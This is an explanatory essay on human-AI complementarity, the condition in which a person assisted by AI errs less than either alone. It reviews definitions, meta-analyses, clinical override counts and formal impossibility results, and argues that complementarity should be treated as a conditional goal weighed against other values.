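# Human-AI complementarity as a conditional goal, and how to weigh it against other values

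## What is human-AI complementarity, and why did it become a goal?

A person and an AI system achieve human-AI complementarity when they make fewer errors together than either would make alone. The idea is used in research on AI-assisted decisions, where software offers a judgment and a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor reads a scan or a judge sets bail. Since about 2020, many researchers in that field have treated complementarity as the goal.

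Skin cancer diagnosis is one example. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, built an AI system called PanDerm and tested it with 41 clinicians on an online platform. Clinicians looked at a magnified image of a pigmented spot and chose one of seven diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary mole. They then saw PanDerm's probability for each diagnosis, shown as bars and numbers, and chose again. Their first answers were right 69% of the time, and their second answers 80%. PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time.

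The advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 11 points overall and by 17 among the least experienced. But the software alone scored one point higher than the clinicians it assisted, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so someone who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer them to the software. Whether the experiment counts as a success depends on whether the assisted clinicians are compared with unassisted clinicians or with the software alone.

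### The definition

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines a *task* as a set of possible inputs (here, images), a set of possible answers (seven diagnoses) and a rule for scoring an answer against the truth. The *loss* is the average of those scores over a set of cases. It measures how wrong a set of judgments is, so lower is better. The simplest loss is the share of cases answered wrongly. For house price estimates, the loss might be the average error in dollars.

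The *protocol* is the fixed set of rules the person follows to consult the AI system and reach a final answer. In the PanDerm experiment, clinicians answered, looked at the probabilities, and answered again. Showing the probabilities first would be a different protocol and could produce a different error rate, even with the same clinicians and software. A *human-AI team* consists of a person who makes a judgment with an AI system's help and that system.

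A team achieves complementarity on a set of cases when

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{AI}})$$

where each *L* is a loss on those same cases. The inequality is strict, so a team that only ties with its better member does not qualify. The *complementarity gain* is the loss of the better single member minus the loss of the team. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call the same quantity the "complementarity effect".

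Suppose a clinician working alone misdiagnoses 20% of lesions, an AI system alone misdiagnoses 15%, and the clinician with the system's advice misdiagnoses 12%. The gain is 3 percentage points, because it is measured against the AI system, the better of the two alone. The clinician's larger improvement, from 20% to 12%, is not part of this gain. In the PanDerm figures, the loss is 31% for clinicians alone, 19% for the AI system alone and 20% for the two together, so the gain is minus one percentage point.

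If the team in the example instead errs on 17% of lesions, it still does better than the clinician alone but worse than the software, which errs on 15%, so it doesn't achieve complementarity. Researchers call this *augmentation*, meaning that the team beats the unaided person, whether or not it also beats the AI system. At 22%, the team would do worse than either member alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, describe these three outcomes and show that all of them can occur with the same average losses for the person and the algorithm. The outcome depends on how the person uses the advice and on which cases each of them tends to get wrong.

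Augmentation and complementarity are easy to confuse because many studies only compare people with and without AI help. The meta-analysis *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* pooled ten such studies. With AI assistance, clinicians' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) rose from 74.8% to 81.1%, and their specificity (the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared) rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. These results are good evidence of augmentation, but testing for complementarity would also require figures for the software alone on the same images.

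The terms vary between papers. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call complementarity "synergy" and split it into two inequalities that must both hold. The team must be more accurate than the person ("human augmentation") and more accurate than the AI ("AI augmentation").

### How a team can beat its better member

Combining a better source of answers with a worse one can improve on the better one, because the source that is worse on average may still be better on some cases. Donahue and colleagues divide a task into what one may call *case types*, classes of cases on which the person and the AI each have a single error rate. In their worked example, two case types are equally common, and the losses, on an arbitrary scale, are as follows.

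| | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Case type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The person in this example gives the AI three quarters of the weight on the first type and their own judgment three quarters on the second. The team doesn't beat the stronger member on either type. It still has the lowest average, because each member is weak on one type and the person relies mostly on the stronger member for each. If the weights were reversed, the team would do worse than the AI alone.

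In this model the team's loss on each case type always lies between the person's and the AI's. Ferrario and colleagues use the word *reliance* for protocols with a closely related restriction, that the final answer is always either the person's own or the AI's. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which covers any use of advice. Keeping one's own answer is self-reliance, and adopting the AI's is AI reliance. Reliance is "appropriate" when a person who started out wrong follows correct advice, or a person who started out right ignores bad advice.

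Ferrario and colleagues describe complementarity as an extension of reliance, because exchanging information can lead the human and the AI to an answer that neither gave at first. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumor while the AI system's output is "no cancer". The radiologist sees which regions of the scan drove that output, combines this with the patient's history, and reaches the correct diagnosis of a benign growth, an answer that no rule for choosing between the original two could have produced.

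A team can rely on one member's answer in every case and still achieve complementarity, because reliance is about where the final answer comes from, not how good it is. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up set of 25 cases. The AI system gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, but they are both wrong on only 5. A team that only chose between the two answers, and picked the correct one whenever there was one, would make 5 errors, compared with 13 for the AI alone.

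No real team chooses that well, and the one in their example makes 9 errors, for a gain of 4 cases. The 4 is a net figure:

- Of the 8 cases that the person alone had right and the AI had wrong, the team gets 3 right.
- Of the 5 cases that defeated both, the team works out 3.
- The team spoils 2 cases that the AI alone would have got right.

So 13 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 9. The same gain could have come from quite different behavior, such as choosing well in 4 of the 8 cases and changing nothing else. An evaluator cannot tell from the gain alone which happened.

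### Where the idea came from

The hope that people and computers might do better together long predates current research. Hemmer and colleagues trace it to J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 vision of human-machine symbiosis, and also find it in "hybrid intelligence", which Dellermann and colleagues defined in 2019 partly by results better than people or AI could have achieved separately. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues were already writing that teams often do best when both members know "how and when to complement one another". They studied one thing the person needs in order to do this, an accurate understanding of when the AI errs.

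The concept took its current form in a dispute about AI explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2021, re-examined studies which had found that people decide better when an AI system explains its recommendations. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with help, while the model alone was off by $200,000. Across the paper's table of earlier work, explanations had moved people closer to the AI's level, but judged only on accuracy, it would have been better to use the AI alone. The paper proposed a stricter standard, "complementary performance", in which the team is more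 accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

They then tested whether explanations could help a team outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Across three tasks (judging the sentiment of beer reviews and of book reviews, and answering law school admission questions), 1,626 participants worked with AI advice. The teams outperformed both in every teaming condition. But explanations brought no significant improvement over displaying the AI's confidence, and they made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The researchers had picked test items on which the AI was roughly as accurate as the participants, which leaves the most room for each to correct the other. The experiment therefore shows that complementarity can happen when conditions favor it, but provides little evidence about an AI system that is far better than its user.

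Other researchers quickly adopted the new standard. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2021) built a literature review and a research agenda around it in *Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems*. A year later, Donahue and colleagues credited Bansal and colleagues with the definition and turned it into a mathematical model.

### What made it attractive

Complementarity is appealing partly because it focuses on the team's decision, which is the one that affects people. Developers usually train an AI system to be as accurate as possible on its own. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) argues that this can be the wrong target. In its model, a person accepts the system's recommendation when the system's stated confidence is high, and otherwise works the case out unaided, which takes effort. The system's accuracy then matters only on the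 cases where the person would accept its recommendation. A developer can improve the team's results by making the system more accurate on those cases, even if it becomes less accurate on the cases the person would handle alone.

Training a simple classifier this way on one artificial dataset lowered its own accuracy by 16.5 points, from 85.8%, but raised the team's measured utility from 0.593 to 0.654. This utility score rises with correct decisions and falls with mistakes and effort. On hospital mortality data, the same method lowered measured utility from 0.800 to 0.765. A more accurate system does not necessarily make a better team, but this training technique had mixed results.

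An evaluator can also measure complementarity, using past cases with known answers and the predictions that the person, the AI and the team made for each. Ferrario and colleagues point out that collecting this data takes more work than an ordinary accuracy test, because someone has to record the interaction itself: the separate predictions, any revisions to them, and the protocol that led to the final answer. Much other research is about whether people trust AI systems and whether their trust matches how trustworthy the systems are. Both philosophers and researchers in human-AI interaction have heavily criticized those notions. Comparing the losses of the person, the AI and the team doesn't require an evaluator to measure attitudes or settle what trust in a machine would be.

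Complementarity also gives a practical reason to pay for both a person and an AI system. Bansal, Wu and colleagues reason that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it adds something to the decision. If either member alone does as well as the team, involving the other does not improve accuracy. Donahue and colleagues therefore say that complementarity creates "the strongest incentive for adoption" of a combined system, but they do not make it a condition of success. Where people currently decide unaided, a team that is more accurate than the person but less accurate than the algorithm is still an improvement.

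Much of the literature is less guarded. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) begin by calling complementarity the "gold standard" in human-AI collaboration without defending the phrase, presumably because they expected no objection from readers. Campagner and colleagues (October 2026) call it the "primary objective" of human-AI interaction. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) ends with a call for methods that explicitly optimize for it. Complementarity has remained the standard even though the meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026) found that teams on average outperform people working alone but do not outperform the human or the AI, whichever does better alone.

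Ferrario and colleagues think complementarity should be demoted from a standard to a conditional goal, worth pursuing only where the human-AI team also meets other requirements. Some of these are epistemic (bearing on whether the team's answers deserve belief) and others are ethical.

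## How often do teams beat both the person and the AI?

On average, teams don't beat both. The main evidence is *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone released in October 2026. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people did a task with generative AI, such as a chatbot that drafts text or code.

The researchers express these results as Hedges' *g*, which puts different kinds of scores on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. The average team scored about half a standard deviation higher than people working alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team outscored roughly 70% of unaided people. Teams scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the better of the person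 or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The 95% confidence intervals, 0.45 to 0.61 and −0.52 to −0.18, both exclude zero.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the review. They followed citations outward from a starting set of papers, screened 15,495 records, and kept only peer-reviewed experiments in English. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI model, from a different family, checked another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the extracted data.

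The −0.35 figure is the one that bears on complementarity, but it is based on much less evidence than the other, with 171 results from 54 experiments. Most experimenters never measured the AI alone, and those who did may have studied different kinds of task from the rest. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the figure to −0.20, so the effect seems reliably negative, but its size is uncertain.

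An average also doesn't show how often teams succeed. About 94% of the variation among those results is beyond what chance would produce, so many teams could have beaten both the person and the AI even though the average was negative. The results also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, which aren't interchangeable.

The same pattern appeared in older research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted things. Teams did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23). The confidence intervals for this −0.23 and the newer review's −0.35 overlap widely, and the two reviews included different kinds of study, so the difference is not good evidence of a decline over time.

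The earlier review is more informative about when teams succeed. Teams beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled papers shows this contrast across tasks with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

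### Did people have time to learn?

People need practice to learn when to trust themselves, and most of these experiments offered little. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study was a single session with a median of 30 trials and no practice round, and only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on whether an answer was right. All of the experiments took place in a laboratory or online rather than in a real workplace.

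Studies with feedback had an estimated *g* of 0.12 relative to the better of the person and the AI, compared with −0.17 for studies without it. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its recommendations, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The researchers interpret this to mean that explanations help people who can find out whether the explanations are any good.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, and the credible interval for their estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study varied feedback while holding everything else fixed. One of the ten feedback studies, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, used questions chosen in a way that favored complementarity with or without feedback. The effect kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues added each of the 2024 review's other variables to their analysis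 in turn, but they say that only experiments that vary the opportunity to learn can settle the question.

Learning of this sort also has limits. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, participants learned to go along with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. Someone who learns only to follow the AI will match its performance, which removes the shortfall but doesn't produce a complementarity gain. For that, the person must depart from the AI on the right cases. Outside the laboratory, feedback is also often late or missing. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct.

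### When one member is at least as good on everything

Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible if one member of the team is at least as good as the other on every type of case. They assume that the team's loss on each type lies between its members' losses. If the AI's loss is no higher than the person's on every type, the team can't have a lower loss than the AI on any type, so it can't have a lower average loss either. The same holds with the roles reversed.

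Where neither member dominates, the outcome depends on where people put their weight. Let $p_i$ be the share of cases that belong to type $i$, let $h_i$ and $a_i$ be the person's and the AI's losses on that type, and let $w_i$ be the weight, from 0 to 1, that the person gives to their own judgment. Under the same assumption,

$$L_{\text{team}} - L_{\text{AI}} = \sum_i p_i\, w_i\, (h_i - a_i)$$

If the AI is better on average, the team achieves complementarity exactly when this sum is negative, which means that the person relies on their own judgment mostly for the types where they outperform the AI. The team cannot achieve it if the person gives their own judgment the same weight for every type.

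In the two-type example from the previous section, the person's loss is 0.95 higher than the AI's on one type and 0.45 lower on the other. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the sum comes to −0.05, and the team wins. Donahue and colleagues give a second example with the same average losses and weights, but with differences of only 0.65 and −0.15. The sum is then about +0.03, and the team loses to the AI. The person behaves equally sensibly in both examples, but in the second they have too small an advantage on the type where they are better. This unevenness between types also raises questions of fairness.

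The person and the AI can complement each other even if both find the same cases hard, such as blurry images, provided one copes with those cases much better than the other.

The impossibility result depends on the assumption, which Donahue and colleagues adopt because complementarity would be trivial to achieve in a model where the team's loss could be anything. But the assumption can fail. If the person errs on 4% of cases of a given type and the AI on 6%, they may err on different cases, and a team that can tell who is right might err on 3%. The assumption also excludes discussions that lead to an answer neither member had. An AI that is better on every type therefore rules out complementarity for teams that only blend the two judgments, and makes it harder for other teams.

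### Why no fixed rule is safe

People rarely know which types of cases favor them, so a team might instead follow whichever member is more confident. Peng and colleagues prove that this isn't safe, even when both members give *calibrated* probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Calibrated means that, for example, the answer is yes in 80% of the cases to which a member gives 80%. They show that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, do worse than the *worse* member, unless it essentially always follows the same member.

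A small invented example shows how this can happen to two calibrated members.

| Number of cases | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | yes |
| 15 | 25% | 80% | no |
| 15 | 80% | 25% | no |
| 5 | 25% | 25% | yes |

Suppose an AI gives yes an 80% chance in 75 cases, and yes is correct in 60 of them. It gives yes a 25% chance in another 20 cases, and yes is correct in 5. Both the AI and the person it works with are perfectly calibrated, and each alone makes 20 errors. Suppose also that whenever they disagree, the more confident one gives yes an 80% chance, but the correct answer is no. A team that follows its more confident member answers yes in all of those cases and makes 35 errors in total. Averaging the two probabilities also leads to 35 errors.

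Each member's 80% is accurate on its own, but not once the other member is known to disagree, and a rule fixed in advance can't adjust for that. The one exception is when a calibrated member gives exactly 0% or 100%, because that answer is right whatever the other member believes. This allows a modest kind of teamwork in which one member decides and the other intervenes only when it is certain of a mistake.

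The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't rule out complementarity in any particular setting. Someone who had seen how past disagreements in the table turned out would learn to answer no whenever the two disagree, and would make 5 errors where each member alone makes 20. Peng and colleagues find that methods for combining predictions can succeed if the members' predictions are independent, or if there is data on how those predictions and the true answers vary together. Since nobody can usually guarantee that a person and an AI judge independently, they consider data the more promising route. Their result also gives some theoretical support to the case for feedback, because a person would learn these patterns through feedback.

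### A window that can close

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens as the AI improves but the person keeps using it the same way. In their model, the person and the AI each have evidence about an unknown quantity, some of it shared. For example, a doctor and a diagnostic system may both have used the same blood test. The person's only mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as fully independent, and so count the shared evidence twice.

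Write $\tau_P$ and $\tau_A$ for the precision of the person's and the AI's evidence (higher is better), $\tau_0$ for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, and $s$ for the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared errors are

$$L_{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_P}, \qquad L_{\text{AI}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A}, \qquad L_{\text{team}} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2s\,\tau_A}{T^2}$$

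where $T = \tau_0 + \tau_P + \tau_A$. The first term of the team's loss is what the person would achieve if the two sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap.

These formulas give the range of AI precision in which the team beats both members. The figures here use $\tau_0 = \tau_P = 1$, as Amin and colleagues do in their plots. If the person already has 45% of the AI's evidence, the team beats both with any AI up to about 1.55 times as precise as the person. Beyond that, the AI does better alone. At 67% overlap, the team beats both only when the AI is between 0.68 and 1.10 times as precise as the person. A weaker AI makes the person worse, because the double counting hurts accuracy more than the new evidence helps. At 85% overlap, the team doesn't beat both at any level of AI precision.

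An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the person's and the AI's evidence overlapped would always gain from combining them, as long as each side knew something the other didn't. So the window closes in this model because of how people use the AI, and training or a better interface could widen it. But if the person's habits stay fixed and there is any overlap, a good enough AI always does better alone. These results concern an idealized quantity with bell-shaped errors, and the researchers leave measuring overlap in real professions to future work. The results do agree in direction with the 2024 meta-analysis, where teams gained when the person was stronger and lost when the AI was.

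In this model, the team can beat both members even with only one type of case. Donahue and colleagues' assumption would rule that out. A person and an AI that misjudge a quantity in different ways can average out their errors, just as two people can.

### Overrides in seven clinical studies

For decisions with a right and a wrong answer, Campagner and colleagues give a test that needs no theory of how people think. Suppose the team always keeps an answer that the person and the AI agree on. The team then differs from the AI only when it chooses the person's answer over the AI's, so it beats the AI if and only if those choices are right more often than wrong. By the same logic, it beats the person if it is right more often than wrong when it chooses the AI's answer over the person's. To achieve complementarity, the team only needs to pass the test against whichever of the two is better alone.

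They applied this to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in every study except the spinal X-ray and colorectal ones. The last two columns count decisions in which the clinician and the AI had disagreed.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Sided with the person: right / wrong | Sided with the AI: right / wrong |
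|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
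| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

Three of the seven teams achieved complementarity. In those three, the clinicians on their own were at least slightly better than the AI, while in the other four the AI was better. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from only seven orthopedists and twelve images.

In the knee MRI study, the radiologists' overrides were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, which put the team 36 correct decisions behind the AI. In 12 other cases, the radiologists abandoned an answer on which they and the AI had agreed, and they were wrong in 11 of them, which widened the gap by another 10. In total, the team made 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI, a difference of 3 percentage points.

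When the endoscopists diagnosing colorectal lesions disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer correctly 954 times and mistakenly 251 times, so they easily beat the AI alone. Beating their own unaided performance was harder, because they were more accurate than the AI. They did that too, since switching to the AI's answer was right 827 times and wrong 540 times. They also ended up right in 245 cases where both first answers had been wrong, and wrong in 173 where both had been right. In total, they made 359 more correct decisions than they had alone, a gain of 3.4 percentage points.

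Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit that description well. In the knee study, the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements (87%), and in the other three failures, clinicians kept theirs in roughly 70%. They often overrode the AI but chose badly when to do so. The radiologists were right in 44% of all disagreements and in 46% of those where they kept their answer, so their choice of when to insist was barely better than chance. The colorectal endoscopists were right in 58% of all disagreements and in 79% of those where they kept their answer. The two groups differed in how well they could tell when they were right, a skill that Berger and colleagues hope feedback would teach.

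### A stricter benchmark

Some recent impossibility results, which seem broader than these and at odds with the three successes, use a different definition of complementarity. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares the team with the better member *on each single case*, while the usual definition compares it with whichever member is better on average.

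Hemmer and colleagues' example of 25 made-up cases shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. The team made 9 errors, fewer than the AI's 13, but someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would have made only 5. The team therefore made 4 more errors than the stricter benchmark.

Ferrario proves that a team that always adopts one of its members' answers can never beat this benchmark, and can only tie it by always choosing the better answer. The same is true on yes-or-no questions, under all the common scoring methods, for a team that settles on a probability between its members' probabilities. One member's probability is already closer to the truth, and moving it toward the other's can only worsen the score. But a team can beat both members when estimating a quantity. If the person says 90, the AI says 110 and the truth is 100, the average is more accurate than either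 estimate.

None of the seven clinical teams passes the stricter benchmark. Even the colorectal endoscopists made 2,090 errors, although both first answers were wrong in only 1,371 cases. Ferrario recommends this benchmark where individual errors matter a great deal, as in medical diagnosis or court decisions, and accepts the usual one where the real alternative is to use a single member for everything. The stricter benchmark works well as a measure of how much better a team could have done with the answers it had, but it is hard to defend as a test for deployment, since no hospital can employ someone who always knows whether to believe the person or the AI.

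### What an absolute demand would rule out

Even the usual definition excludes many useful systems. All four clinical teams that failed to meet it were more accurate than the clinicians alone. With the heart tracings, assistance cut errors from 342 to 282 out of 840 decisions. A hospital that insisted on complementarity would reject that assistance. It would be even more accurate if it could let the AI decide alone. But as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, legal, ethical and safety concerns sometimes rule out full automation, and then the hospital would be left with the 342 errors.

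A better AI makes complementarity harder to achieve. In Amin and colleagues' model with 45% overlap, a team achieves complementarity when the AI's evidence is 1.5 times as precise as the person's, because the team's loss is 0.396 and the AI's is 0.400. If the AI's evidence is twice as precise, the team's loss falls to 0.363 but the AI's falls to 0.333, so the team no longer achieves it. An institution that always required complementarity would approve the first AI and reject the second, even though the same person makes smaller errors with the second.

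## Why is beating both not enough?

Requiring complementarity can lead an institution to reject a good human-AI team. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it can also lead the institution to accept a bad one. The error rates of two invented teams illustrate both problems.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 45% | 44% | 42% | Yes |
| Team B | 6% | 2% | 2.2% | No |

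Team A achieves complementarity with a gain of two percentage points, but it is still wrong in 42 cases out of 100. A coin toss would be wrong in about 50 if the question were yes-or-no and each answer were right half the time. Nobody should accept a diagnosis from this team, so complementarity is not sufficient for a team to be any good.

Team B makes about one nineteenth as many errors as Team A, but it lacks complementarity because the AI alone does slightly better. On a test of 1,000 cases, the AI alone would make 20 errors and the team 22, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI's help still removes almost two thirds of the person's errors, cutting the error rate from 6% to 2.2%. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the AI can't be used alone, and the team is clearly the better choice. So complementarity isn't necessary for a team to be the best option available,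 either.

Ferrario and colleagues make the point about necessity with an AI that never errs. No team can make fewer than zero errors, so a person who always defers to this AI is part of a flawless team that lacks complementarity. They call the case degenerate and note that an evaluator could avoid it by counting ties as successes. Counting ties wouldn't help Team B, which loses narrowly. To pass Team B, an evaluator would have to allow a small shortfall, and how small depends on the value of the person's involvement, which can't be determined from the error rates alone.

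### The argument, premise by premise

Ferrario and colleagues conclude that complementarity is "at best, a conditional desideratum", or conditional goal. They don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A team achieves complementarity when its loss is lower than the person's alone and the AI's alone.
2. This compares the team only with its own members, so it sets no limit on how often the team may be wrong.
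3. It also covers only what the loss measures, which is usually predictive error averaged over a dataset.
4. Many decisions must meet requirements that such a loss leaves out. The system must predict the right thing, for example, and someone must be accountable for the result.
5. A team can therefore achieve complementarity while violating one of these requirements.
6. If it does, its lower error rate doesn't make it worth having.

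Hardly anyone would dispute the first five, at least for the losses researchers normally use. The argument depends mostly on the sixth, for which Ferrario and colleagues offer the least support. They say only that in high-stakes settings these other requirements "function as practical constraints" on what counts as an acceptable way to decide.

The sixth premise is convincing for some requirements. Suppose a hospital wants to know who is ill but scores predictions against billing codes. A team that predicts those codes better than either of its members has achieved nothing for patients. But if a team catches more cancers because the doctor spends twice as long on each scan, the gain is real, whether or not it is worth the doctor's extra time. So violating a requirement sometimes cancels the value of a gain and sometimes only counts against it, and "conditional" means something different in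 each case.

### Four complaints, and what they support

Ferrario and colleagues make four complaints about complementarity: it has a thin theoretical basis, it is no use when a decision is being made, it leaves out other values, and it leaves out the size and cost of the gain. They draw their conclusion from the complaint about other values, and the other three support it less than one might expect.

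Researchers often explain complementarity by saying that people and AI systems have different information and abilities. This explanation relies on a model in which a decision-maker takes in information, processes it and produces an output. Ferrario and colleagues object that the model is too general. Researchers apply it to all kinds of technology, and it doesn't explain how a person and an AI compare their answers and settle on one.

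Campagner and colleagues extend the test they applied to the seven clinical studies to cover teams that sometimes abandon an answer the person and the AI agreed on. They prove that the extended condition is necessary and sufficient for complementarity.

This states precisely which corrections must outnumber which mistakes, but it doesn't explain why a radiologist notices one of the AI's errors and misses another. Campagner and colleagues suggest that this depends largely on *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well a person's confidence tracks whether they are right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the same skill in a mathematical model, together with the correlation between human and machine errors, and draws on older research about when crowds judge well. In June 2026, Ferrario still described formal work on the subject as limited.

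The complaint is partly right, but it has little to do with whether complementarity is worth wanting. Doctors had good reason to value aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked.

Knowing that doctors and an AI did better together last year than either did alone doesn't help a doctor decide whether to follow the AI on today's scan. Complementarity can only be calculated once the answers are known, and if she knew the answer for this scan, she wouldn't need the AI. Last year's result may also no longer hold if the developer has updated the system, the patients have changed or the doctors have learned new habits.

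All of this is equally true of ordinary accuracy, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody infers that accuracy is only conditionally worth having. The complaint shows that a record of complementarity should be used as evidence about whether a way of working is reliable, which is the role Ferrario and colleagues go on to give it. Some warning signs also appear before the true answers are known. Campagner and colleagues recommend monitoring how often people and the AI disagree, and a hospital can count disagreements the same day.

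**Other values.** The third, fourth and fifth premises come from this complaint. Besides validity and accountability, Ferrario and colleagues list robustness when conditions change, transparency, fairness, limited resources and compliance with the law. They add that a team could achieve complementarity while wearing out the person who monitors the AI or losing patients' trust. An average over a whole dataset can also hide a group for whom the team does worse.

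Complementarity is a yes-or-no property, so very different results can count the same. In the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, the large gain on spinal X-rays and the small one on ulcerative colitis both count as successes. The team looking for inflammatory lesions counts as a failure, even though AI assistance improved its clinicians' accuracy more than it did in the ulcerative colitis study.

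The label can also hide poor use of advice. When endoscopists in the ulcerative colitis study started out wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer two thirds of the time. The team still beat both the endoscopists and the AI working alone because the endoscopists were much better at rejecting bad advice than at accepting good advice, but that result doesn't show how much improvement the team missed.

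Researchers can deal with the problem of size by publishing how large the gain is. Ferrario and colleagues accept that a continuous measure could replace the yes-or-no one and say their argument would still hold. That seems correct, so the missing sizes show only that the metric is incomplete. Staff time matters more to the conclusion. It is one of the values that an error rate leaves out, and a team can use more of it than the gain is worth. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for staff time from the gain.

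### Could a wider loss function rescue the goal?

If time belongs in the calculation, perhaps everything else that matters does too. The argument that beating both is not enough depends on the loss leaving something out, and the evaluator chooses the loss. If the loss includes fairness, effort, accountability and the rest, a team that beats both of its members is better all things considered, and the goal is no longer conditional on anything.

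This is the most serious objection to the argument, partly because both sides already allow performance to be measured as utility, which the objection relies on. Donahue and colleagues treat lower loss as equivalent to greater payoff or utility. Ferrario and colleagues say that complementarity could be defined over utilities and that this "does not affect our core argument", but they don't explain why.

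Counting effort as well as accuracy can change which teams succeed. In the model that Bansal and colleagues used to train AI systems for teamwork, a right decision earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and working a case out unaided loses half a point for effort. Their simulated person is always right when they make that effort, so no team could beat this person on accuracy. On the hospital mortality data, however, the person alone would score only 0.50 once effort is counted. The ordinary AI system was right 88.1% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would score 0.881 − 0.119, or about 0.76. The team scored 0.80, which achieves complementarity, because the person saves effort on the cases where the AI is confident.

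Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it, have debated a more ambitious version of the same idea. According to the "reward hypothesis", any goal can be expressed as maximizing a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a claim by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that one reward signal can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", among other things.

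Suppose a hospital does have a complete measure, covering everything it cares about. It can let the doctor decide alone, let the AI decide alone, or use the team. The team achieves complementarity on this measure if it scores highest of the three, and the hospital should then choose it, just as it should choose the AI if the AI scores highest. Its aim is to pick the best option, so it would be odd to hope in advance that the best option will be the team.

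Aiming to beat both could even lead the hospital to choose badly. Suppose two AI systems are for sale, and the hospital scores every option on its complete measure, where higher is better.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| With system X | 50 | 90 | 88 |
| With system Y | 50 | 70 | 75 |

Only system Y produces complementarity, but by the hospital's own complete measure, the AI and the team with system X are both better than anything system Y can offer. A wider loss doesn't fix this, because the problem is comparing a team with its own members (the second premise).

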